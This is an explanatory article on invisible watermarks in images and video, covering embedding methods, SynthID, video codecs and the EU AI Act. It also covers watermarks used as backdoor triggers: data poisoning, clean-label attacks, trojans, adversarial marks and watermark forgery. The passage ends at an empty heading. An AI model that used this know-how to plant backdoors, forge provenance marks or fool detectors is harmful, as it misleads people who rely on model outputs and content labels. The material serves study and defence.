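# Digital watermarks in images and video, and attacks that use them as triggers

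## What a watermark is and what a trigger is

A digital watermark is a pattern added to an image or video so that a matching program can find it later. Most watermarks are invisible to people. Owners of pictures use them to trace copies and prove ownership, and companies that run image generators use them to label the images their systems produce. A trigger is a pattern that makes a program that interprets images give an answer an attacker chose, such as "bus" for a photograph of a truck. The same pattern can be both a watermark and a trigger. A good watermark is easy for a machine to detect and hard for a person to notice, and an attacker wants the same two properties in a trigger.

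### Images as numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture (Krishna, 2026), gives the example of a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high, which has 1.44 million numbers. Nobody can see the difference when a hundred thousand of them change by one, for example from 117 to 118, but a program that has the list of altered pixels can detect the change with near certainty.

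The patchwork method, one of the early techniques that Podilchuk and Delp (2001) survey, shows why. The owner secretly picks two sets of N pixels, A and B, then raises the brightness of every pixel in A by 1 and lowers that of every pixel in B by 1. To check for the mark, a program adds up the brightness values in A and subtracts those in B. The expected result is 0 for an unmarked photograph, because the two sums should roughly cancel, and 2N for the marked one.

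The mark is easier to detect when N is larger. Suppose that the difference between two randomly chosen pixels has a standard deviation of 80 steps. The chance differences partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of N, while the mark's share grows with N itself. With 100 pairs, the mark adds 200 to a total whose standard deviation is about 800, which is too little to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 pairs, it adds 200,000 to a total whose standard deviation is about 25,000. That is a shift of nearly eight standard deviations, which an unmarked picture would almost never show by chance. No such detector can rule out chance entirely, so every watermarking scheme has a false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly flags.

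The encoder is the program that adds the mark, and the decoder reads it back. This simple form of Patchwork shows only that the mark is there. Other watermarks carry a payload, which is a message in bits, such as a serial number or the identifier of an AI model.

### Logos, metadata and secret messages

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines watermarking as embedding information in the content itself (for an image, the pixels) rather than in a separate channel. That definition includes overt watermarks, such as the half-transparent logo across a stock photograph. However, "watermark" alone usually means an invisible one, and the logo is called a "visible watermark". The difference matters much less to a machine than to people, because a machine receives both kinds as pixel values.

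Metadata is the separate channel. Its best-known current form is the Content Credential, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing tool records facts about the file, such as who made it and whether AI was involved, signs them digitally and attaches them as a packet. The packet is cryptographically bound to the file, so any change to the file invalidates the credential (C2PA, 2025). A valid credential is evidence that a known party signed the record and that nobody has tampered with it, but not that the recorded facts are true.

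Taking a screenshot can remove the packet, and so can re-exporting the file through a tool that drops metadata. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a watermark can survive such handling, but it holds little data, and attackers can in some cases remove or fake it. The guidance therefore suggests using the two together, with the watermark as a pointer back to the lost packet. It adds a third technique, fingerprinting, in which a program computes a number from the picture and looks it up in a database, without changing the picture.

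This difference is decisive for attacks on image-reading models. A model that takes in only pixels never receives the metadata, so a forged credential cannot change its answer. It does receive a watermark, because the watermark is part of the pixels.

Steganography is the field closest to watermarking, and the two share many techniques. Podilchuk and Delp distinguish them by what is valuable and what is secret. In steganography, the message matters, the picture is a disposable cover, and the message's existence must stay hidden. In watermarking, the picture matters, and the embedding method is typically public, with only a key kept secret. A company can announce that it watermarks every image it generates without defeating the purpose, but an attacker who hides a trigger must keep its existence secret. A watermark trigger (a trigger that is itself a watermark, or that a watermarking method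 embeds) is therefore closer to steganography in this respect, whatever method produced it.

Owners can also watermark a model so that they can recognise copies of it. NIST treats this as a different task, with some overlap in techniques.

### How a model learns to label pictures

An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out one score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. Programmers can write explicit rules for sorting a list of numbers, but, as Krishna points out, there is no obvious way to do so for recognising a cat, or for that matter a truck. They work from examples instead:

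1. They collect pictures and attach the correct label to each.
2. They start with a model whose internal numbers, the weights, are random, and measure how wrong its scores are on the labelled pictures. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to shrink the error, over and over.
3. They test the result on pictures that played no part in the training.

For each label, the simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Krishna gives the example of a four-pixel picture with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For the label "cat", the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a score of −96.8. The same calculation with other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and about 61 for "ship", so the answer is "dog", the label with the highest score.

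If every pixel in set A has a weight of 1, every pixel in set B a weight of −1 and all the others 0, the classifier's score is the same as the patchwork decoder's sum. At this level, a watermark detector and an image classifier work the same way, and both can respond strongly to many tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums with other operations in between. Their behaviour is far harder to work out by hand, but they are still sensitive to these changes.

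An object detector locates objects in a picture as well as labelling them. People prepare its training pictures by drawing a labelled box around each object, and the training procedure penalises misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and users normally ignore boxes that score below some threshold. The only error an attacker can cause in a classifier is a wrong label, but with a detector the attacker can also try to make the box around a truck disappear or make a box appear on an empty road.

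### Triggers, backdoors and adversarial examples

A classifier for photographs of vehicles labels a picture of a truck as "truck". An attacker adds a small mark to the picture, and the label changes to "bus". If the attacker chose that outcome, the mark is a trigger. Most of the field's terms describe how the mark came to have this effect.

The attacker may have put the mark on some truck pictures, relabelled them "bus" and slipped them into the training set, which is called data poisoning. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and in the altered pictures the mark predicts "bus" perfectly. The finished model then has a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, also known in US intelligence research as a trojan. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit the first such attack to Gu and colleagues, whose BadNets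 of 2017 used a small patch in this way. Later attackers avoided relabelling, for example by marking only pictures that already showed buses. These "clean-label" attacks typically need more altered pictures, but they are more realistic, because an outsider who can contribute pictures often cannot control their labels.

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The poison rate is the share of training pictures the attacker altered, so 100 out of 10,000 is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of marked pictures that the model labels as the attacker intended, so if 950 of 1,000 marked trucks come out as "bus", it is 95%. Clean accuracy is how often the model is right on pictures without the mark, and a competent attacker barely changes it. Backdoors are hard to catch because they do nothing until the trigger appears, and the test pictures do not contain it. Vassilev and colleagues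 note that poisoning that degrades a model across the board, by contrast, usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

A good trigger is rare in normal use. If every tenth truck carried the mark, users would soon notice the model labelling trucks as buses. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from the US intelligence agencies' research arm, makes this point and adds that the trigger can be an ordinary object. Its example is a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

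A second possibility is that nobody tampered with the training, and the attacker used the finished model to work out which small changes to this photograph would raise the "bus" score above the "truck" score. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In the toy classifier, the attacker would raise each pixel whose weight favours "bus" and lower each pixel whose weight counts against it. Changing every pixel slightly has little effect on the scores with four pixels but can have a large effect with a million. An adversarial alteration is usually made for one picture, but some attacks compute a single alteration that works across a whole set. The attacker can reuse that alteration as a trigger, even though the model was never trained to respond to it.

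A mark can also acquire its effect by accident. Suppose that most of the bus photographs in the training set came from one picture agency and carried its watermark. The model can then learn to associate the watermark with buses, and an attacker who finds this out can put the watermark on a truck to make the model label it a bus. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such a weakness a natural trojan and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

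Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The agency's watermark and the attacker's mark differ in who added them and why, but the training procedure has no access to that information.

### Four ways a watermark can steer a machine

A watermark can influence a machine's behavior in four ways. The three histories of the marked truck illustrate three of them, and the fourth involves a machine used only to detect watermarks.

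**Forging a watermark.** Forgery means making a detector find a watermark in an image that the watermark's owner never marked. Someone could put an AI company's watermark on a genuine photograph of a truck, and a website that relies on the detector would then label the photograph AI-generated. The attacker needs control of the image and a way to produce the watermark. NIST observes that if a scheme uses a random key, publishing the key could let anyone apply the watermark. However, keeping the key private means that the public cannot check images for itself.

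**Exploiting a mark that a model learned by accident.** The attacker again controls only the input. The mark is hard to find because nobody chose it, so the attacker has to guess it from what is known about the training data or try different marks on the model. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the mark causes.

**Adding a mark computed to fool an unaltered model.** The attacker again needs to control only the input, but computing the mark requires information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. Black-box attacks are more practical, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

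**Planting a response to a mark during training** requires the most from the attacker. These backdoor attacks are the only ones in the catalogue that need control of both the training data and the later input. However, an attacker who can change the model's weights directly, or the code that trains it, does not need to change the data.

| Way | Control of the input | Control of the training data | Control of the model | What else the attacker needs |
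|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a mark that a detector accepts | Yes | No | No | The key, the encoder or another way to reproduce the mark |
| Exploiting a mark learned by accident | Yes | No | No | To find out which mark works |
| Adding a mark computed to fool an untouched model | Yes | No | No | The model's weights, answers to queries, or a similar model to practise on |
| Planting a response during training | Yes | Yes, or else control of the model or its training code | Only as a substitute for the training data | A victim who uses the altered data, code or model |

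Planting may be more likely than the table alone suggests, though it looks like the least likely of the four there. An attacker who plants a response chooses both the mark and the wrong answer, and does not depend on a weakness that happens to exist. Access to training may also be easier to get than it sounds. Reese and colleagues describe an industry that builds on public datasets and on models already trained by third parties, which no single organisation can realistically vet in full. Their programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because the organisation that deploys a model often never sees the data that went into it.

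An attacker can also meet the "control of the input" condition without editing an image file. They can paint the mark on the truck and let someone else take the photograph, provided the mark still works when photographed. If the trigger is something like IARPA's military patch, which is already present when the attacker wants the model to fail, the attacker may not need to add anything.

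## How a watermark is embedded in an image and read back

A patchwork decoder can detect that a mark is present, as long as no pixel has moved since encoding. Later methods also carry a message, and many survive the compression and resizing common online. They differ mainly in which numbers the encoder changes and whether a person designs the change or it is learned through training.

### Overwriting the last bit

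A computer stores each pixel value as eight bits, the last of which is worth only 1. The simplest encoder overwrites this least significant bit, in one value after another, with the bits of its message. In binary, 117 is 01110101, so storing a 1 leaves it unchanged and storing a 0 changes it to 116. The decoder reads the last bits. An 800 by 600 colour picture has room for 1.44 million bits, or about 30,000 words of plain text.

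JPEG compression destroys the message. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to save space. The rebuilt pixels are close to the originals, but errors of two or three steps are common. Any odd error flips the last bit, and odd and even errors are about equally likely, so the decoder gets about half of the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing. The message survives exact copying and formats that compress without loss, such as PNG.

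### Marking frequencies instead of pixels

JPEG's rounding acts on the pattern strengths, so an encoder that changes those strengths has more control over what survives. The 64 patterns are waves. The first is flat, the next few are slow gradients from one side of the block to the other, and the last is close to a fine checkerboard. Multiplying the 64 pixel values by the values of one pattern and adding up the products gives that pattern's strength, or coefficient. Doing this for all 64 patterns is called the discrete cosine transform (DCT). It is reversible, so an encoder can transform a block, alter some coefficients and transform it back. Changing one coefficient by 8 changes each pixel by at most 2.

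At a typical quality setting, JPEG rounds the coefficients of broad patterns to multiples of 5 or so, and those of the finest patterns to multiples of 50 or more. A small change to a fine pattern is nearly invisible, but the rounding usually erases it. A change to a broad pattern survives, but it can show up as blotches in a clear sky. Many designers therefore put the watermark in the middle frequencies. Cox and colleagues argued in 1997 for marking the coefficients that contribute most to the picture, because processing that ruins those also ruins the picture. They applied the DCT to the whole image and marked its 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness.

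The wavelet transform is the main alternative. It splits a picture into a half-size copy and three layers of detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then repeatedly splits the smaller copy in the same way. Each coefficient describes detail of one size at one place, so an encoder can put more of the mark into textured areas such as foliage or gravel, where people overlook it, and less into smooth areas.

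### Spread spectrum

Cox and colleagues called their method spread spectrum, after a radio technique that spreads a weak signal over a wide band. In its simplest form, the encoder takes N coefficients c₁ to c_N and a secret pattern w₁ to w_N of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, and computes

c′ᵢ = cᵢ + α wᵢ

where α is the strength of the mark. To look for the mark, the decoder multiplies each coefficient it receives by the matching entry of the pattern and takes the average:

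T = (1/N) Σ c′ᵢ wᵢ = α + (1/N) Σ cᵢ wᵢ

The α is recovered in full because each wᵢ squared is 1. The remaining sum comes from the picture itself and averages about zero because the pattern's signs are unrelated to the picture.

With 10,000 coefficients that have a standard deviation of 10, and a mark of strength 1, the average T is 1 for a marked picture and 0 for an unmarked one, with a standard error of 10/√10,000 = 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard errors from each. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unmarked picture exceeds the threshold about once in 3.5 million tests, even though the mark changes each coefficient by only a tenth of the standard deviation. Patchwork uses the same calculation on pixels, with +1 for set A and −1 for set B.

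The mark degrades slowly under noise. If compression adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 to every coefficient, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the threshold is still 3.5 standard errors from both averages. Geometric changes do much more damage. If someone crops off a few columns of pixels, the decoder multiplies each coefficient by the wrong entry of the pattern, and the average falls to about 0 even though most of the mark is still in the picture. The decoder then has to try many alignments, and each try adds to the chance of a false alarm.

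Cox and colleagues tested a different version, which scaled each change to the size of the coefficient. Its decoder subtracted the original picture before looking for the mark. Subtraction removes the largest source of noise, but it requires the original. A website checking pictures from strangers needs a blind decoder, like the one in the worked case, which uses only the picture being checked.

### Quantization index modulation

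The original image acts as noise for a blind decoder, but the encoder has the exact original. Chen and Wornell (2001) exploited this with quantization index modulation. Their encoder moves a coefficient to the nearest point on one of two grids, chosen according to the message, instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

With a step of 8, the grid for bit 0 consists of the multiples of 8, and the grid for bit 1 of the numbers halfway between them (4, 12, 20, 28 and so on). For a coefficient c and a bit b, the encoder writes

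c′ = 8 × round((c − 4b)/8) + 4b

The encoder moves a coefficient of 21 to the nearest point on the grid for the bit it is embedding, which is 24 for bit 0 or 20 for bit 1. The decoder reads the bit whose grid has the point nearest to the value it receives. Neighbouring points of the two grids are 4 apart, so noise below 2 doesn't change the bit. A 24 that arrives as 25.7 still reads as 0, but if it arrives as 26.3, the nearest point is 28 and the decoder reads a 1.

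Without noise, this decoder makes no errors, however much the coefficients vary. Ten thousand coefficients can carry 10,000 bits, whereas in the spread-spectrum example they were all needed to show that a mark was there. But the method is fragile. Raising a picture's contrast by 10% turns 24 into 26.4, which is decoded as the wrong bit, while the same change only raises the spread-spectrum average from 1 to 1.1. Designers can use a larger step, repeat each bit many times, or combine both methods by applying the two grids to a weighted sum of many coefficients, but each of these makes the mark more visible or reduces the number of bits it can carry.

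### Training an encoder and a decoder together

In 2018, Zhu and colleagues introduced HiDDeN, a system that learns the watermark pattern by training two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the sum of two errors, which measure how visibly the marked image differs from the original and how many message bits the decoder gets wrong. A third network learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and training penalizes the encoder whenever this third network succeeds.

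During training, the program damages the picture between the encoder and the decoder by cropping it, blurring it or imitating JPEG compression. Marks that do not survive produce wrong bits, so training pushes the encoder towards more durable marks. JPEG itself can't be used for this step, because training requires calculating how a slight change in the encoder's output affects the decoder's error, and JPEG's rounding makes most slight changes disappear. HiDDeN uses an approximation without the rounding.

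StegaStamp (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2020) applies the same idea to printed pictures. Training distorts the images to imitate a photograph of a print or a screen, with a tilted viewpoint, blur, shifted colours, noise and compression. The decoder can then recover the message from a phone photo of the printed picture, which later made StegaStamp useful for planting triggers.

### SynthID-Image

Google DeepMind's system is the best-documented watermark in large-scale use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it marks all of Google's AI-generated images. The system also uses a trained encoder and decoder, and the encoder adds the watermark to the finished image, whichever model produced it.

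Call the encoder f and the decoder g. For a picture x and a randomly chosen alteration τ, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + loss(g(τ(x)), "unmarked")

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalises the decoder for failing to detect the watermark in an altered picture, and the second penalises it for detecting one in an altered picture that has none. The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. Ideally the loss would count mistakes, but a slight change in the decoder's score leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show how to adjust the decoder during training. The designers instead use a smooth substitute that falls as the score moves towards the right answer.

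The formula averages over random alterations, so it prepares the system for ordinary handling. An attacker can instead search for the one alteration that defeats the decoder, and Gowal and colleagues describe this worst-case problem as largely unsolved.

The team chose 30 basic alterations, including crops, small rotations, flips, several kinds of noise, photo filters, and overlaid text and logos. Each was something an ordinary phone or app could apply, and the result still looked like a reasonable version of the same picture. Earlier work had often left out simple alterations such as flips, or had tested only one fixed strength, even though a neural network can cope with a 90-degree rotation and still fail on a small one.

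SynthID-Image treats detecting a mark and reading its payload as separate tasks. The encoder also receives a random string of bits as the payload, and training penalises each bit that the decoder gets wrong. A separate output gives a score for whether any mark is present. Many other systems have only the bits, so they detect a mark by counting how many match an expected string. When Gowal and colleagues made their own system, SynthID-Image, detect marks this way, it missed more of them. With combined alterations at full strength, it found about 92% of the marked pictures, compared with 98% using the separate score.

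**Calibration.** After training, the developers still have to decide how high a score counts as a detection. One common shortcut assumes that an unmarked picture produces each bit like a fair coin toss, and calculates the false positive rate from that. Real decoders usually do not behave this way. SynthID-Image instead compares each new picture with a reserve of n pictures known to be unmarked, using

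p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 9,999 reserve pictures, four of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Flagging only pictures with p of at most 0.001 keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%. With n reserve pictures, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million takes about a million reserve pictures. A second reserve, made up of marked pictures, allows a matching test for false negatives, and the system can abstain when the two tests are inconclusive. The guarantee holds only while the reserve resembles the pictures people submit. Developers can replace the reserve without retraining the decoder.

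**Visibility.** The formula needs a measure of visible difference, but Gowal and colleagues found that no automatic measure could replace human judgment. During development, team members tried to pick the marked version of an image from a side-by-side pair. The target was a success rate within 10 percentage points of guessing. For the published comparison, outside raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. The team collected 10,000 ratings per system on 1,000 generated images, and excluded raters who missed too many deliberately flawed images. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most. Two of the rival systems scored well on the automatic measures but poorly with the raters. Black-and-white photographs, flat logos and slow gradients are the hardest to mark invisibly, because they have little texture to hide a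 pattern in.

The team also tested robustness by marking 10,000 photographs with each system, applying the 30 alterations, and counting how many marks the decoder still found. It set each threshold so that the false positive rate averaged 0.1% when the alterations were at full strength. The competing systems included Meta's Watermark Anything (WAM) and VideoSeal, and Microsoft's InvisMark.

| System | Payload in bits | Marks found, random strength | Marks found, full strength | Noise only, full strength | Spatial changes only, full strength |
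|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.96% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 | 90.6% | 83.4% | 100% | 76.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 97.8% | 51.7% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 15.6% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70.2% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 50.1% |

All five systems detect nearly every mark in unaltered images. StegaStamp's row shows the alignment problem again. The system still detects every mark after full-strength noise, but it misses most of them after crops, flips and rotations.

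SynthID-O also read 99.6% of its payload bits correctly at random strength and 98.1% at full strength, without error correction. If errors struck bits independently, 99.6% accuracy per bit would leave only about 57% of the 136-bit payloads entirely correct. The true share should be higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst-damaged pictures.

The developer tested its own product, on alterations that the same team chose and tuned. The rival systems were designed for other alterations, with StegaStamp designed for cameras, so part of the gap reflects what each system was trained on. Still, a gap of 16 percentage points over the nearest rival at full strength is hard to explain by the choice of test alone, particularly as SynthID-O's watermark was also the least visible.

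### Marking during generation

All the methods so far add a mark to a finished picture. An image generator can also produce pictures that contain the mark from the start. Most methods for this use diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Many of these models work on a compressed description of the picture, and a final stage turns that description into pixels.

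Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, changes the generator's last stage so that it watermarks every picture. The developers first train an encoder and decoder as in HiDDeN and keep only the decoder. They then retrain that last stage until the decoder reads the same string of bits from every picture. Someone who downloads the generator can't skip the marking by deleting a line of code, because the mark comes from the weights.

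Tree-Ring, by Wen and colleagues (2023), writes a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of the starting noise, and the generator then runs as usual. To check a picture, a program runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings. The mark influences the composition of the whole picture rather than adding a separate layer of small changes on top.

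Some methods that mark a picture during generation provably preserve the quality of each picture, which marking afterwards cannot do. Gowal and colleagues still chose to mark afterwards, mostly for practical reasons. Google runs many generators and keeps replacing them, and a mark that depends on one generator needs its own detector or a detector trained to cover several. Running a diffusion process backwards to read a mark is slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect pictures to be checked several orders of magnitude more often than they are marked. Marking during generation can also make a model's pictures less varied, which is very hard to test for, whereas anyone can compare a picture before and after a separate encoder marks it.

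Their argument is strongest for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. It is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the user can leave out the separate encoder.

### Invisibility, robustness and payload

Every method so far must balance how well the mark stays hidden, how much damage it survives and how many bits it carries. The spread-spectrum example shows how large the tradeoff is. Suppose the encoder splits the 10,000 coefficients evenly among a message's bits, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0.

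With ten bits, each bit has 1,000 coefficients, the standard error is 0.32, and the decoder misreads fewer than one bit in a thousand. With 100 bits, each has 100 coefficients, and the standard error is 1, as large as the mark itself. The decoder then misreads 16% of the bits, and the chance of reading the full message correctly is about one in 30 million. Increasing the strength from 1 to 4 raises that chance to 99.7%, but each coefficient then changes by four times as much. Error-correcting codes use the available room far better than this simple scheme, but they add redundant bits, so there is still a trade-off between message length, reliability and mark strength.

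The measured results show the same trade-off. StegaStamp resists noise but leaves the most visible marks in the comparison, and WAM, which is second on robustness, carries only 32 bits. SynthID-O does better than most of its rivals on robustness, visibility and capacity, so the older systems had not reached the limit of what is possible. The trade-off also depends on the image. Gowal and colleagues report that not marking the most difficult images, such as nearly uniform ones, considerably improves the trade-off for the rest.

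A trigger is easier to design than a company's label because it needs to carry only one bit, present or absent. The attacker can therefore focus on keeping the watermark hidden and making it survive damage.

### Deployment and the law in late 2026

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. By the time of the 2025 paper it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and in May 2026 Google put the total at over 100 billion images and videos. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao and ElevenLabs as other companies that now use it. According to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, OpenAI embeds the mark in material from ChatGPT and its API, and runs a checking tool for still images and audio. Since August 2026, Google's users have been able to remove the visible mark, but the invisible one stays, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow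 users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

An encoder deployed on this scale is hard to replace. Developers can update a decoder whenever a new attack appears, but images already in circulation keep their existing watermark and any weakness in it. Decoders will have to recognise old versions of the watermark for years.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to make sure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment published by the Council of the European Union (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the grace period has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act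 Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The Act does not require watermarks specifically. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) also accepts metadata, fingerprints, logging and combinations of these. To satisfy the law, a mark must come with a means of detecting it. The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and the guidelines define robustness as withstanding both common alterations and deliberate attacks. All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the accepted state of the art. No existing watermark withstands every skilled attacker, so a successful attack does not by itself put a provider in breach.

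Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, changes that leave the substance of the input alone, or output from systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The guidelines also exempt material that passes between machines without any person seeing it. An image-reading model can therefore receive synthetic pictures that lawfully carry no mark.

Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drew up for the European Commission and that appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can demonstrate compliance more simply, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*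 (2026) describes the two layers the code generally calls for in images and video as digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. C2PA's guidance recommends the same pairing.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. At present, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another. To address this, the code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). They could, for example, use a shared detector, a standard interface that passes each query to the right company, or a publicly readable signpost in the picture that identifies the detector to use.

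## How watermarks are embedded in video

A video is a sequence of still pictures, usually 24 to 60 a second, so any watermark encoder for still pictures can mark it one frame at a time, but the results are often poor. A pattern that nobody would notice in a photograph can shimmer when it changes 25 times a second, and video compression discards far more detail than JPEG does. Editing also drops, repeats and re-times frames, so the decoder may be unable to identify which frame it is reading. However, a ten-second clip at 25 frames a second gives the decoder 250 chances to find the mark.

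### Repeating the pattern or changing it

If the encoder adds the same pattern to every frame, an attacker can average frames from many different scenes, so that the pictures cancel out and the pattern remains. In the earlier spread-spectrum example, a mark of strength 1 was added to coefficients with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 900 unrelated frames reduces that standard deviation to about 0.33 and leaves the mark at 1, so the attacker gets the right sign for about 999 of every 1,000 entries in the pattern.

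Using a fresh random pattern in each frame prevents this, but lets an attacker weaken the watermark by averaging frames. In a still shot, replacing each frame with the average of five neighbouring frames barely changes the picture but cuts each frame's own pattern to a fifth of its strength. Changing patterns also cause flicker, which is most visible on still surfaces such as walls.

One compromise is to use the same pattern throughout a scene and change it at the cut, which hides the switch. Averaging frames within a scene then no longer weakens the mark, and averaging frames across scenes mixes different patterns. A long scene with a lot of movement can still reveal its pattern to an attacker who averages its frames.

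Learned encoders add a further problem because they fit the mark to the picture. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, found that the image watermark TrustMark produced shadowy artefacts that followed moving objects. Standard quality scores often fail to reflect such flaws. Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) describes visible artefacts in videos that scored well during the company's own deployment. Engineers removed these artefacts only after crowdsourced inspection.

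### What a codec discards

Uncompressed high-definition video at 25 frames a second takes up about 155 megabytes per second, while a typical stream takes up well under one. Codecs such as H.264, H.265 and AV1 compress video this much largely by storing only occasional frames, called keyframes, as complete pictures. For the frames in between, the codec finds similar blocks in frames it has already processed, records how far each block has moved (its motion vector), and stores the remaining difference after coarse rounding.

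When a watermark changes between two frames, the codec can round the change away. For example, if the change adds 2 to one coefficient of the difference between the frames, and the codec rounds to multiples of 20, the 2 becomes 0 and the viewer receives the previous frame's mark again. A mark that stays the same survives better because the codec copies it along with the block. But when a car drives across the picture, the codec can copy the car's blocks, including the old mark, to a place where the watermark decoder looks for a different part of the pattern.

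The mark also makes the video harder to compress. Meta's first version needed about 20% more data for the same quality. Choosing more carefully which frames to mark removed most of that increase, with little loss of accuracy.

Some older methods avoid the rounding by writing the mark into the compressed stream. They slightly alter motion vectors, usually the longer ones, or the variable-length codes that represent the compressed data. This suits a publisher who controls the final file. Such a mark depends on one compression standard, so the publisher has to embed it again whenever someone converts the video to another (Cao, Yang and colleagues, *COVER*, 2026). These methods are a poor fit for social media platforms, which routinely re-encode uploads.

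### Training through a codec

Learned systems instead include compression in training, where a codec's rounding causes the same difficulty as JPEG's. DVMark and VHNet, both from 2023, use another neural network trained to imitate the codec. Video Seal runs the real H.264 codec during training, but calculates how to adjust the encoder as if the codec had left every pixel unchanged. This crude approximation worked. In Fernandez and colleagues' experiments, training on images first and then adding video with compression gave the best results, while training on video alone failed.

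COVER trains with simple imitations of four kinds of damage: rounding with block edges, blur, resizing, and loss of colour detail. It embeds the mark by altering the compact description of the clip produced by a video generator's autoencoder, which then turns the altered description back into video. Such a description captures broad structure, which codecs are designed to preserve. When Cao and colleagues left out the imitation of rounding, average accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points and worst-case accuracy by 8.4, more than when they left out any other imitation. All four imitations work within single frames, so the training does not cover the copying of blocks between frames.

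### Adding up evidence over frames

A mark too weak to detect reliably in one frame can be easy to detect over a whole clip. Suppose each frame gives a score that averages 0.5 if the video is marked and 0 if it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With one frame and a threshold of 0.25, the decoder is wrong 40% of the time.

If the frames' scores are independent, the total over N frames averages 0.5N for a marked video, and its standard deviation is √N. The distance between marked and unmarked videos, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

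0.5N / √N = 0.5√N

With 100 frames (four seconds of video), the distance is 5, and a threshold halfway gives an error rate of 0.6%. With 400 frames, the distance is 10, and the error rate falls to about one in 3.5 million.

Real frames are not independent. A blind decoder's main source of noise is the picture itself, and in a still shot, nearly the same picture meets the same pattern in every frame and produces nearly the same error. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, then N frames are worth only

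N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 400 frames count as 9.8. The distance falls from 10 to 1.6, and the error rate rises to 22%. Adding more frames of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 frames. A decoder therefore learns more from ten short shots than from one long one. Changing the pattern from frame to frame would make the errors more independent, but codecs tend to discard exactly those changes.

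The number of frames the decoder has matters more than how it combines them. Video Seal averages the raw score for each bit over all frames, then decides whether the bit is 0 or 1. Accuracy rose with the number of frames, but giving more weight to frames with confident scores raised it only from 73.0% to 74.2% under combined edits. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of combining frames. Combining raw scores generally worked better than first rounding each frame's scores to bits, since rounding discards information about confidence. Medians were more robust than means, because a few frames with extreme scores can dominate a mean.

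### Finding the right frame again

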